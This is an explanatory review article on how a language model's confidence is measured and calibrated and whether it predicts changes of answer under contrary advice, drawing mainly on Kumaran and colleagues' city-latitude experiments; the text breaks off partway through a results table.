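# Does a language model's internal confidence predict and drive its later behaviour? Evidence from changes of mind

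## What confidence means in a language model and how it is measured

A language model's confidence in an answer is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The term comes from research on human and animal decision-making, where it means the same thing. Language models give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones, so with a usable estimate of the chance of error, people would know which answers to check.

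A model's confidence might also predict what it will do next, such as whether it will keep or change an answer when someone challenges it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, using questions about the latitude of cities. They found that models switched answers more often when their initial confidence had been low. It is harder to establish whether the low confidence helped cause the switch. Both the predictive and the causal claim depend on how the researchers measured confidence, and there is more than one way to do it.

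### Confidence from the answer probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities.

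For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter needs only the token that names the option. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to reply with "My answer is:" followed by a letter, and read the logits for "a" and "b" at that point. The probability of the chosen letter is called the log-probability confidence, because software usually reports such probabilities as logarithms. Confidence in free-text answers is harder to measure because the probability of a sentence reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the fact.

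Raw probabilities of this kind tend to be too extreme. If the logit for "a" exceeds the logit for "b" by 4, softmax gives "a" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made popular. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

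Here *z* stands for the logits and *p* for the resulting probabilities. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. At *T* = 3.3, the logit gap of 4 shrinks to 1.21, and the 98% becomes 77%. The options stay in the same order, so the chosen answer doesn't change.

Kumaran and colleagues used a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. They tried different temperatures on 40,000 questions kept out of the main experiment and chose the one that brought confidence closest to accuracy. In one of the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested, adjusting the temperature alone cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

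The researcher finds the temperature after the model has run, using the correct answers, and nothing inside the model changes. "Calibrated" log-probability confidence therefore rescales the model's output, and the temperature needed depends somewhat on the questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, needed a temperature of 3.5 on city latitudes but 4.1 on the trivia questions in a later study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), the raw numbers need so much flattening because reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both damage the fairly good calibration that language models have after their initial training on text.

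The method requires either logits or log-probabilities, and Mattei and Loureiro show that scaling gives identical results from both. Both are available from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but companies that sell access to closed models restrict them. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, an article for software developers, Google returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any. The claim about OpenAI seems slightly too strong, because users in a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, report getting some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and, for a time, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. Because of these restrictions, most of the evidence on log-probability confidence comes from open or older models. Kumaran and colleagues,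 for example, could observe OpenAI's o1-preview changing its answers but had no logits from which to compute its confidence.

### Stated ratings and probes

The easiest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. The rating it gives, in words or numbers, is its stated confidence, which most papers call "verbal confidence". In the 2026 study, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own answer, and had it pick one of ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method works on any model that accepts a prompt. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) could compare 15 leading models, open and closed, on the same 200 questions because he needed only their replies. The drawback is that the rating is itself generated text, and how the model arrives at it is a separate research question.

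The most intrusive method looks at activations, the numbers that the network computes internally at each layer as it processes each token. A linear probe is a small formula that researchers fit to those numbers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard form:

$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector *h* holds the activations at one layer, *w* assigns a weight to each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers collect many answers, mark each as right or wrong, fit the weights on some of them and test the probe on the rest. The probe's output for a new answer is called a belief score. This method requires marked answers and full access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

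Correctness is only one of the things a probe can be trained to detect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) trains one set of probes to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict the confidence rating the model gave. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also trains probes to predict whether the model will later change its answer, a target that can be defined without reference to confidence. A probe may also succeed by picking up something shallow, such as the topic of the question, so the second paper compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the words and lengths of the question and answer.

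The three methods do not measure the same quantity, or at least do not measure it cleanly. Across the four models in the 2026 study, the correlation between calibrated log-probability confidence and stated confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4. A finding about "confidence" based on one measure may therefore not hold for another.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways that have surprisingly little to do with each other.

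Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. For example, Guo and colleagues explain that out of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which a perfect score is zero. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

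Discrimination is how well a score tells two kinds of case apart, such as right and wrong answers. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC can also measure how well the score separates answers that the model later changed from answers that it kept.

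Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. If it gives every answer a confidence of 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. If it instead gives the seven right answers 99% and the three wrong ones 95%, the scores separate them perfectly and the AUROC is 1. But average confidence is then about 98% against an accuracy of 70%, so the ECE, with all ten answers in one bin, is 0.28.

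In one study of mathematics, a model greatly overestimated its chances of success but still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. It resolved nine of the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, or 10%, against an average stated probability of 62%, for an ECE of 0.513. The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The model resolved about 5% of the 42 conjectures that it rated in the fifties and three of the eight that it rated in the eighties. This ranking rests on only nine successes, several of which shared a method of proof, and the design leaves out every problem that the model rated below 50%. The probabilities were also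 forecasts about work not yet done, which differ a little from confidence in an answer already given.

Temperature scaling corrects calibration but does little for discrimination. With two options, it has no effect on discrimination because it applies the same increasing function to every confidence value, which preserves their order. With more than two options, the order can change. Kumaran and colleagues' statement that AUROC is unaffected in their 2026 study, which used four options, is therefore only approximately true. Suppose that on one question the chosen option leads one rival by 1 logit and the other two by 20, while on another it leads all three rivals by 2.2. Raw confidence is 73% on the first question and 75% on the second. At a temperature of 4.1, confidence is 56% on the first and 36% on the second, which reverses the order of the two questions.

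Full access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones either. In the 2026 study, log-probability confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.62 in Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of the Google model. A probe on the activations just before the answer reached only 0.59.

Discrimination is what matters for forecasting a change of mind. A confidence score that is 20 points too high on every question can still identify the answers most likely to change. Calibration matters for judging whether the confidence was too high or too low.

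### Overconfident compared with what?

The simplest standard is actual accuracy. A model is overconfident by this standard if its average confidence on a set of questions is higher than the share it gets right, and underconfident if it is lower. ECE can't distinguish the two because it uses only the absolute size of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using a preregistered analysis plan. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. In a task the team designed, models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within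 a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they gave 34% on average, while the true figure, from official life tables, was under 10%.

People show the same pattern, which may arise simply because confidence follows accuracy only loosely. If so, confidence will fall too little when questions get harder, producing overconfidence, and rise too little when they get easier. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

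The other standard is an ideal observer, a calculation by Bayes' rule of how far confidence ought to move after new information. Say a model has 77% confidence in "a" when it learns that an adviser with 70% accuracy chose "b". If "a" is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of choosing "b"; if "a" is wrong, a 70% chance. Confidence in "a" should become

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.77}{0.3 \times 0.77 + 0.7 \times 0.23} \approx 0.59$$

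A model that drops to 40% has overreacted, and on this standard it is underconfident.

The verdicts can conflict, because the ideal observer assumes that the model's starting confidence is accurate. Suppose the answers that the model holds at 77% confidence are right only 60% of the time, and the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. After contrary advice, the first answer is then right about 39% of the time. The model that moved to 59% updated exactly as the ideal observer would, but it is 20 points overconfident relative to its accuracy. The model that fell to 40% overreacted by the ideal observer's standard, yet its confidence nearly matches its accuracy.

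The 2025 experiment had to use the ideal observer as its standard for reactions to advice because the adviser was fictional. Kumaran and colleagues made up its answers and its accuracy to suit each condition, so the real share of correct answers after "70% accurate" advice would not have shown how a model should have responded.

### Confidence as a guide to action

Psychologists and neuroscientists study confidence largely because it guides behaviour. As Kumaran and colleagues recount in the 2026 paper, low confidence can lead a person to change their mind or look for more information, while high confidence lets them plan further steps that depend on a decision. Animals can't report their confidence as a number, so researchers infer it from whether an animal takes a test or opts out, and from how long it will wait for a reward that comes only if it was right.

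Researchers can set up a counterpart of each of these behaviours for a language model. Confidence predicts a behaviour if knowing the confidence improves one's guess about what the model will do. A correlation alone cannot establish that confidence also causes the behaviour, which means that changing only the confidence would change what the model does.

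## Initial confidence as a predictor of changed answers

The most detailed evidence that a language model's confidence predicts its later choices comes from the study of city latitudes by Kumaran and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. They posted it as a preprint in July 2025, and the figures given here come from that version. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 under a new title, *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*.

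### The two-turn experiment

In the first turn, the model answers a question with two options, such as "What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak? a) 16.8 b) 25.3". Kumaran and colleagues made the wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true latitude. They aimed for the model to answer about three-quarters of the questions correctly, and Gemma 3 12B got 76% right. They recorded which option the model picked and its calibrated log-probability confidence in that option.

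In the second turn, the model sees the question again, followed by a message about a fictional adviser, described as another language model with the same training data. The message gives the adviser's stated accuracy and usually its answer, and prompts the model to make a final choice. The experiment either keeps the model's first answer in the transcript or replaces it with "xx". The adviser agrees with the first answer, picks the other option, or has its own answer replaced with "xx". Its stated accuracy ranges from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

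The experiment has 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each, giving 72,000 final answers, while Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o answered 500 questions per condition. When the adviser's answer is blank, its accuracy has nothing to apply to, so the six accuracy levels are six runs of the same test. The experiment is easier to think of as six situations, with the first answer shown or hidden and the advice agreeing, opposing or absent.

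Hiding the first answer gives a measurement that psychologists can't get from people. To measure how initial confidence affects a later choice, an experimenter has to ask for a first choice, which the person may then stick to because they are sure of it or just because they remember giving it. About the best the experimenter can do is wait before asking again. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people guessed the answers to eight general-knowledge questions twice, either back to back or three weeks apart. Averaging a person's two guesses cancels out some of the error, but only to the extent that the second guess is independent of the first. In Vul and Pashler's data, averaging cut the squared error of the first guesses by 8% with no delay and by 18% after three weeks, presumably because people who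 guessed again immediately relied more on their first guess.

An experiment on a language model needs no delay, because the model's only record of a conversation is the text in its prompt, and the first answer can be deleted from that text. Reading the model's confidence from its logits also leaves no record in the prompt, whereas a person who has just rated their confidence will remember the rating. Kumaran and colleagues could therefore measure the model's confidence in an answer and then have it choose again with no record of the answer or the measurement.

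The researchers count a change of mind whenever the final answer differs from the first, even if the model couldn't see the first. Some changes will happen for no good reason, and the condition with a hidden first answer and no advice shows how many. Each answer was sampled at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt could produce a different letter. Small differences in wording can also shift the probabilities.

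The reported averages imply that Gemma 3 12B changed about 12% of its answers in this baseline, and its average confidence in its first choice hardly moved. GPT-4o changed 35% of its answers, and its average confidence in its first choice fell by 15 percentage points, although the second prompt gave it no new information about the question. Something about that prompt, perhaps the offer to change the answer, seems to have lowered GPT-4o's confidence in its first choice.

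### How strong is the relationship?

The more confident a model was in its first answer, the less often it changed that answer. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a linear regression across all the conditions and reported an R² of 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.92 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.78 for GPT-4o. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for, up to a maximum of 1.

The R² of 0.96 very probably describes how well average rates of change are predicted. Kumaran and colleagues don't state whether they computed it on averages or on single answers, but the paper's graphs sort answers into bins by confidence and plot the average rate of change in each bin. An R² computed on single answers would almost certainly be lower, because each answer either changes or doesn't. If a model changes 30% of its answers at some level of confidence, no formula based on confidence can identify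 which 30%, and this unexplained variation lowers the R². To reach 0.96 on single answers, confidence and the experimental conditions would have to determine nearly every case, which doesn't fit with the gradual relationship in the baseline.

An invented example shows how much binning can raise R². Suppose a model's confidence levels are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the share of answers it changes falls in a straight line from 50% at the lowest confidence to zero at the highest. With enough answers, the rates of change in the confidence bins lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1. Fitting that line to the same answers individually gives an R² of only 0.11, and the AUROC for using confidence to tell changed answers from kept ones is 0.72.

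The regression also included the type of advice and whether the first answer was visible, and both had very large effects. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed 85% of its answers after opposing advice and almost none after agreeing advice. With the first answer visible, it changed answers only when the adviser disagreed, a result of its choice-supportive bias. Kumaran and colleagues note that confidence still predicts changes of mind after controlling for both factors. This strengthens the finding, but the regression's R² measures how well confidence and the two factors together predict changes. In three of the six situations, there were hardly any changes for confidence to predict. The baseline gives a clearer figure for confidence alone because neither factor varies there. A straight line relating the rate of change to confidence in the baseline has an R² of 0.93.

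The conditions may also explain why GPT-4o has the lowest R² of the three. It changed 88% of its answers after opposing advice when it couldn't see its first answer and 84% when it could, which leaves little variation for confidence to predict. Its bins also held fewer answers than those of Gemma 3 12B, so its rates are noisier.

Analyses of single decisions give much smaller numbers. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o's calibrated confidence to predict whether it would decline to answer a question, with an R² of 0.15. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studied debates between language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On its implicit measure, initial confidence averaged 84.5 out of 100 for answers the models later reconsidered and 88.6 for answers that stayed the same. The gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the paper concludes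 that confidence has limited value as a standalone predictor of changed answers. The models' explicit ratings differed even less, at 96.4 and 97.4. Confidence therefore seems to be a good predictor of how often a model will change answers of a given kind, but much less useful for predicting whether it will change a particular one.

In people too, initial confidence tends to predict only weakly whether a particular choice will change. Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, asked 34 volunteers which of two circles was larger. The volunteers rated their confidence, saw their choice displayed, looked at the same circles again and chose again. They changed their minds on 12.0% of trials when their initial confidence was high and 20.5% when it was low.

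Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda separated high from low confidence within each size difference, so the gap isn't merely due to some pairs of circles being easier to compare than others. The latitude regression had no comparable control for question difficulty, which is one reason Kumaran and colleagues later called their evidence on changes of mind "correlational". The evidence for people is partly experimental. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) raised volunteers' confidence without raising their accuracy, and those whose confidence rose most showed the largest drop in changes of mind.

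### A second test with hidden answers

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found the same relationship with different models and questions, and without an adviser. The models first answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and obscure facts. They later saw each question again without their first answer. With it came a message, sometimes false, that the answer had been incorrect, and an instruction to choose a different one. A control version used a message that the response had been "lost in transmission", which gave a baseline rate of change for each model.

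To do well, a model has to work out what it would have answered before and then avoid that answer. Many of the models partly managed this, though the best increased their rate of change only about half as much as perfect performance would require. Ackerman measured initial uncertainty by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model's probability is spread over the options. Every model for which he could analyse this changed its answer more often when the entropy at its first answer was higher.

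The models were least likely to change their confident answers, even though they had just received feedback that those answers were wrong. Correct use of the feedback would produce the opposite pattern. A model that can identify its earlier answer with high confidence can rule out that option, so it should change its answer every time. A model with no information about its earlier answer would still choose a different option 75% of the time if it picked at random from four, so uncertainty should make changes slightly rarer.

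### Switching thresholds under opposing advice

In the latitude experiment, the relationship between confidence and changes of mind had a different shape when the adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues examined this in Gemma 3 12B with 10,000 questions per condition, keeping the first answer hidden. They used only advisers with a stated accuracy of 50%, 60% or 70%, because more accurate ones led the model to change nearly everything. In the baseline, the rate of change fell steadily as confidence rose. Under opposing advice it stayed close to its maximum over a range of confidence levels and then dropped steeply. The team described the drop with an S-shaped curve:

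$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-b(x - c)}}$$

Here *x* is initial confidence, *a* is the maximum rate of change, *b* sets the steepness and is negative because the curve falls, and *c* is the midpoint of the drop. This curve had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.69 for a straight line.

For each adviser, the fitted curve gives a switching threshold, the initial confidence at which the model changed half of its answers. We can compare these thresholds with those of an ideal observer. On a two-option question, an observer using Bayes' rule would switch whenever the adviser is more likely to be right than the first answer, so the ideal threshold is the adviser's accuracy.

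| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer's threshold | Gemma 3 12B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The thresholds rise with the adviser's accuracy, so the model's choices depended on the quality of the advice as well as its own confidence, as they should. But the thresholds are all far too high. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question does no better than chance, as the prompt stated, so its advice should have had no effect. Yet Gemma 3 12B changed most of the answers in which it had less than 77% confidence. An ideal observer would use that threshold only for an adviser that was right 77% of the time. This is one sign of a general tendency to give opposing advice too much weight.

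Kumaran and colleagues slightly overstate how sharp the drops are when they call them "cliff-like" and say the model abruptly becomes resistant above the threshold. At the slopes they report, which range from −11.8 to −18.5, the proportion of answers changed falls from three-quarters of its maximum to one-quarter over 12 to 19 percentage points of confidence. With two options, confidence in a chosen answer has a range of only about 50 points. When the adviser's accuracy is 70%, the curve has barely passed its midpoint at 100% confidence, which implies that the model still changed roughly a third of the answers it was most certain of. "Cliff-like" is a better description of the results for the 50% adviser, where the curve falls to a few per cent at full confidence.

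The thresholds also depend on temperature scaling. If we undo the scaling, using the temperature of 3.3 that the team chose for this model, confidence levels of 77%, 92% and 96% become raw probabilities of about 98%, 99.97% and 99.997%. All three thresholds would then sit in the top two percentage points, and the baseline's straight line and the S-shaped curves would look different. The difference between the two situations is still real, because both analyses used the same scale. But the 77% threshold applies to the rescaled output, and it would move if the researchers calibrated the model on different questions.

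### From trivia to school mathematics

Latitudes are a narrow topic, so Kumaran and colleagues tested whether what they had learned would carry over to other questions. They first fitted a regression to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that they had converted to a four-option format. One of them asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The model got 40.5% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The part of the regression that predicts changes of mind has this form:

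$$P(\text{change}) = \sigma\big(-(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{confidence} + \beta_2\,\text{advice} + \beta_3\,\text{shown})\big)$$

As before, σ turns the total into a probability. The advice term represents the direction and accuracy of the advice, and "shown" is 1 if the first answer is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A larger total in the inner brackets means a lower chance of a change. Two companion regressions predict the model's final confidence, one for its first choice and one for its final choice. All three regressions share weights for initial confidence and for the visibility of the first answer.

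The team compared four versions of this model by estimating how well each would predict data not used to fit it. Higher scores are better, with no natural maximum. The version with only initial confidence scored about 5,000. Adding advice raised the score to about 8,900, and adding visibility raised it to 14,600. The full version, which gives agreeing and opposing advice separate weights, scored about 17,000. Initial confidence was therefore a useful predictor, but adding the others improved the predictions considerably.

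The fitted weights support the same conclusion. They are 1.14 for confidence and 1.42 for visibility of the first answer. If confidence enters the equation as a number between 0 and 1, as the published formula indicates, raising it from 50% to 100% divides the odds of a changed answer by about 1.8. Making the first answer visible divides them by about 4, and strong opposing advice has an even larger effect. The weights may understate how much initial confidence matters for changes of mind in particular, because the shared weights also had to fit the data on final confidence.

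The team then applied the fitted model to GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of a collection of school mathematics problems. They reported a close fit to both the confidence data and the changes of mind. Initial confidence, advice and visibility together therefore describe Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on arithmetic word problems as well as on trivia questions, which test factual recall.

The transfer test is less informative about confidence itself. All four versions of the regression included initial confidence, so comparing them shows only what advice and visibility add to it. Measuring what confidence adds would have required a version with advice and visibility alone, which would have been especially useful on the mathematics problems. The test also changed only the subject of the questions, keeping the same language model, two-turn prompt and four-option format.

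### Models and answer formats

In all of these experiments, the model gave its answer as a single letter or digit after a fixed phrase. This format left no room for written reasoning, apparently even on the mathematics problems. In ordinary use, a model might work through a problem, notice a mistake and revise its answer before the user sees it. The confidence measured at the first letter has no obvious equivalent in that case. Kumaran and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

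The study can't show whether o1-preview, its only reasoning model, changed its less confident answers more often, because the model's logits weren't available. It changed its answers 43% of the time when they were hidden and 18% when they were shown, similar to the other models. It also answered only 150 questions per condition because running it took a lot of resources.

The relationship nearly disappeared in the weakest model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek. It performed close to chance on latitudes, so the team instead asked it which of two five-digit numbers was divisible by 8, and it got 74% right. It used advice poorly, changing 47% of its answers when the adviser agreed with it and only 34% when the adviser disagreed. The correlation between its initial confidence and its changes of mind was −0.11 (an R² of about 0.01). The team probably computed this on single answers,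 so comparing it with the 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B would exaggerate the difference. Still, the model got most of its answers right even though its confidence barely predicted whether it would keep them.

The latitude study used models from 2023 to early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Ackerman found the same basic relationship in models released as late as July 2025, but only for answers the models couldn't see, and didn't measure switching thresholds. The thresholds come only from Gemma 3 12B, and newer models could well have different ones, since GPT-4o and the two Gemma models differed considerably in how readily they gave up an answer.

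## How seeing its own answer or contrary advice shifts a model's confidence

Kumaran and colleagues designed their latitude experiment mainly to test how the text in a prompt changes a model's confidence. They varied whether the model could see its first answer and what the adviser said about it. The questions were the same in every condition, so any systematic difference between conditions must come from the text. Comparing the conditions therefore measures the causal effect of context, but not the effects of confidence itself.

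Seeing its earlier answer might raise a model's confidence, which might then lead it to keep that answer. Or it might just make the model more likely to write the same letter again, which the researchers would record as higher confidence. This experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the final choice and the final confidence come from the same probabilities and the researchers never varied confidence alone.

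The confidence figures from the latitude study below all measure the model's confidence in its first answer, whether or not it chose that answer again. They are calibrated and based on log-probabilities.

### Sticking with a visible answer

Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5% of its answers when it couldn't see them and 13.1% when it could, averaged across trials with agreeing, opposing and no advice. Without advice, it changed about 12% of hidden answers but never changed a visible one in 12,000 trials. Across all conditions, its confidence in its first answer was 21 percentage points higher when that answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this combination of fewer changes and higher confidence a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

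The model's own earlier answer gives it almost no new evidence about where a city is. Seeing that answer might justify a small rise in confidence if the model interprets the question a little differently each time, because the answer would then act as a weak second opinion. Any such effect should be small here, since Gemma 3 12B gave the same answer about 88% of the time even when the first one was hidden.

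The other models behaved similarly. Seeing its first answer lowered the rate at which Gemma 3 27B changed its answer by 16.7 percentage points and raised its confidence by 0.20. For GPT-4o, the rate fell by 15.3 points and confidence rose by 0.14. When GPT-4o received no advice, seeing its first answer lowered the rate from 35% to 0.7%.

### Three control experiments

The model might simply copy the visible letter without considering the question again. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task on which the model made no mistakes, picking the even number out of two two-digit numbers. In some runs they replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own visible answers, so it must have been using the question. This rules out pure copying, but perhaps not a weaker pull towards the visible letter, since the model kept about a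 quarter of the planted answers. The pull could also be stronger for questions about latitudes, where the model has less knowledge to rely on.

Another possibility is that the model favours a visible answer because information in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in its parameters, such as a vague memory of where a city is. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were there alongside any visible answer. Accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as for real cities. The model changed 33.2% of its hidden answers and 17.2% of its visible ones. This gap of 16 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment, means that most of the bias remained. The preprint's main text reports that the difference between the two experiments was not significant, but a figure caption describes the bias as significantly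 smaller with invented cities.

In the last control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The model changed 31.3% of the answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were visible, a difference that was not significant. The effect of a visible answer therefore depends on whose answer the prompt says it is. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt said nothing like this about the model itself, so part of the change might come from that statement. Even so, good reasoning should produce the opposite result, because agreement from a separate model is better evidence than a repeat of one's own answer.

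Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same effect of ownership using other measures of confidence. They showed six open-weight models a question and a proposed answer, placing the answer in either the model's own earlier message or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. On average, stated confidence was 18 points higher for the model's "own" answers when the models gave percentages and 27 points higher when they chose from verbal labels. A third measure, the probability the model gave the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, was 16 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points depending on the measure.

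For every question, the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have picked. Across the three measures, a model's average confidence in the four options then totalled 198% to 315%, though only one option could be right. When the user supplied the answers, the totals were 135% to 243%. So the boost occurs even when the model didn't produce the answer, as long as the transcript presents the answer as the model's own.

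### How far opposing advice should move confidence

The ideal observer's calculation for opposing advice has a general form. Let *c* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *r* the adviser's accuracy. With two options, the adviser disagrees with a probability of 1 − *r* if the first answer is right and *r* if it is wrong, so the new confidence is

$$c' = \frac{(1-r)\,c}{(1-r)\,c + r\,(1-c)}$$

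The rule is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. Opposing advice from an adviser with 70% accuracy should multiply those odds by 3/7, which leaves them at about 1.7 to 1. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the change is instead 2.58 times as large, the average that Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma 3 12B, confidence drops by 43 points rather than 17, to about 37%, and the model changes its answer.

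The odds formula also shows why an ideal observer's switching threshold equals the adviser's accuracy. Confidence falls below 50% when the odds fall below 1, which happens only if *r*/(1 − *r*) is greater than *c*/(1 − *c*), that is, if *r* is greater than *c*.

Gemma 3 12B's thresholds for the 50%, 60% and 70% advisers were much higher, at 77%, 92% and 96%. At its threshold, a model is evenly split between the two options after seeing the advice, so its starting odds measure how strongly the advice affected it. The 50% adviser's advice cancelled odds of 3.3 to 1, when it should have had no effect. The 60% adviser's cancelled odds of 11.5 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, and the 70% adviser's cancelled 24 to 1 instead of 2.3 to 1.

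### An asymmetry between opposing and agreeing advice

When the first answer was hidden, the models changed their confidence only slightly more than an ideal observer would after agreeing advice, but far more after opposing advice. Gemma 3 12B's changes averaged 1.10 times the ideal observer's after agreement and 2.58 times after disagreement. The ratios were 1.26 and 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B, and 1.08 and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

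Kumaran and colleagues also cite as evidence of overweighting that opposing advice lowered confidence by much more than agreeing advice raised it. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because an ideal observer would show the same asymmetry. Confidence that starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 points but fall by up to 80. Averaged over the six accuracy levels in the experiment, an ideal observer at 80% would lose 31 points after disagreement and gain 11 after agreement. The comparison with the ideal observer is convincing because it accounts for this asymmetry.

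The figure of 2.58 is also an average of ratios that vary with the adviser's accuracy. When a 100% accurate adviser disagrees, an ideal observer gives up its answer completely, so a model can't overreact. Disagreement from a 60% accurate adviser should lower a confidence of 80% by only 7 points, so a model that lost all its confidence would have a ratio of 11. The average must therefore depend heavily on reactions to weak advice. The ratio is undefined for a 50% accurate adviser, since the ideal change is zero, and Kumaran and colleagues don't explain how they handled this.

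None of the three models followed the ideal pattern across confidence levels, either. When an adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees, the ideal drop is 30 points from a confidence of 50%, 33 points from 67%, and only 12 points from 95%, shrinking to zero as confidence approaches certainty.

The asymmetry may arise because models give too little weight to their own starting confidence, as well as too much to the advice. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured the weight that nine models gave to their initial preferences after seeing a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem. An ideal observer would give them a weight of 1. The models' weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, and were lower when the proposed answer came from a software tool than from a user.

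This could produce an asymmetry. Suppose a model at 80% gives its own preference a weight of 0.5, which shrinks its odds from 4 to 1 to their square root, 2 to 1. Suppose it also treats a 70% accurate adviser as if it were 78% accurate. After disagreement its confidence is 36%, far below the ideal 63%, because both errors lower it. After agreement it is 88%, close to the ideal 90%, because the first error lowers it and the second raises it. This doesn't match the latitude results exactly, since Gemma 3 12B finished slightly above the ideal after agreement, and nobody seems to have fitted a calculation of this kind to those data. But it shows that a model can respond almost ideally to agreement while making both errors.

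### When the two biases meet

Seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence, and opposing advice lowers it too much. To measure the combined effect, Kumaran and colleagues computed an over- and underconfidence score, which is the model's final confidence minus the ideal observer's, averaged across trials. A positive score means the model is overconfident.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
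|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agreeing | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
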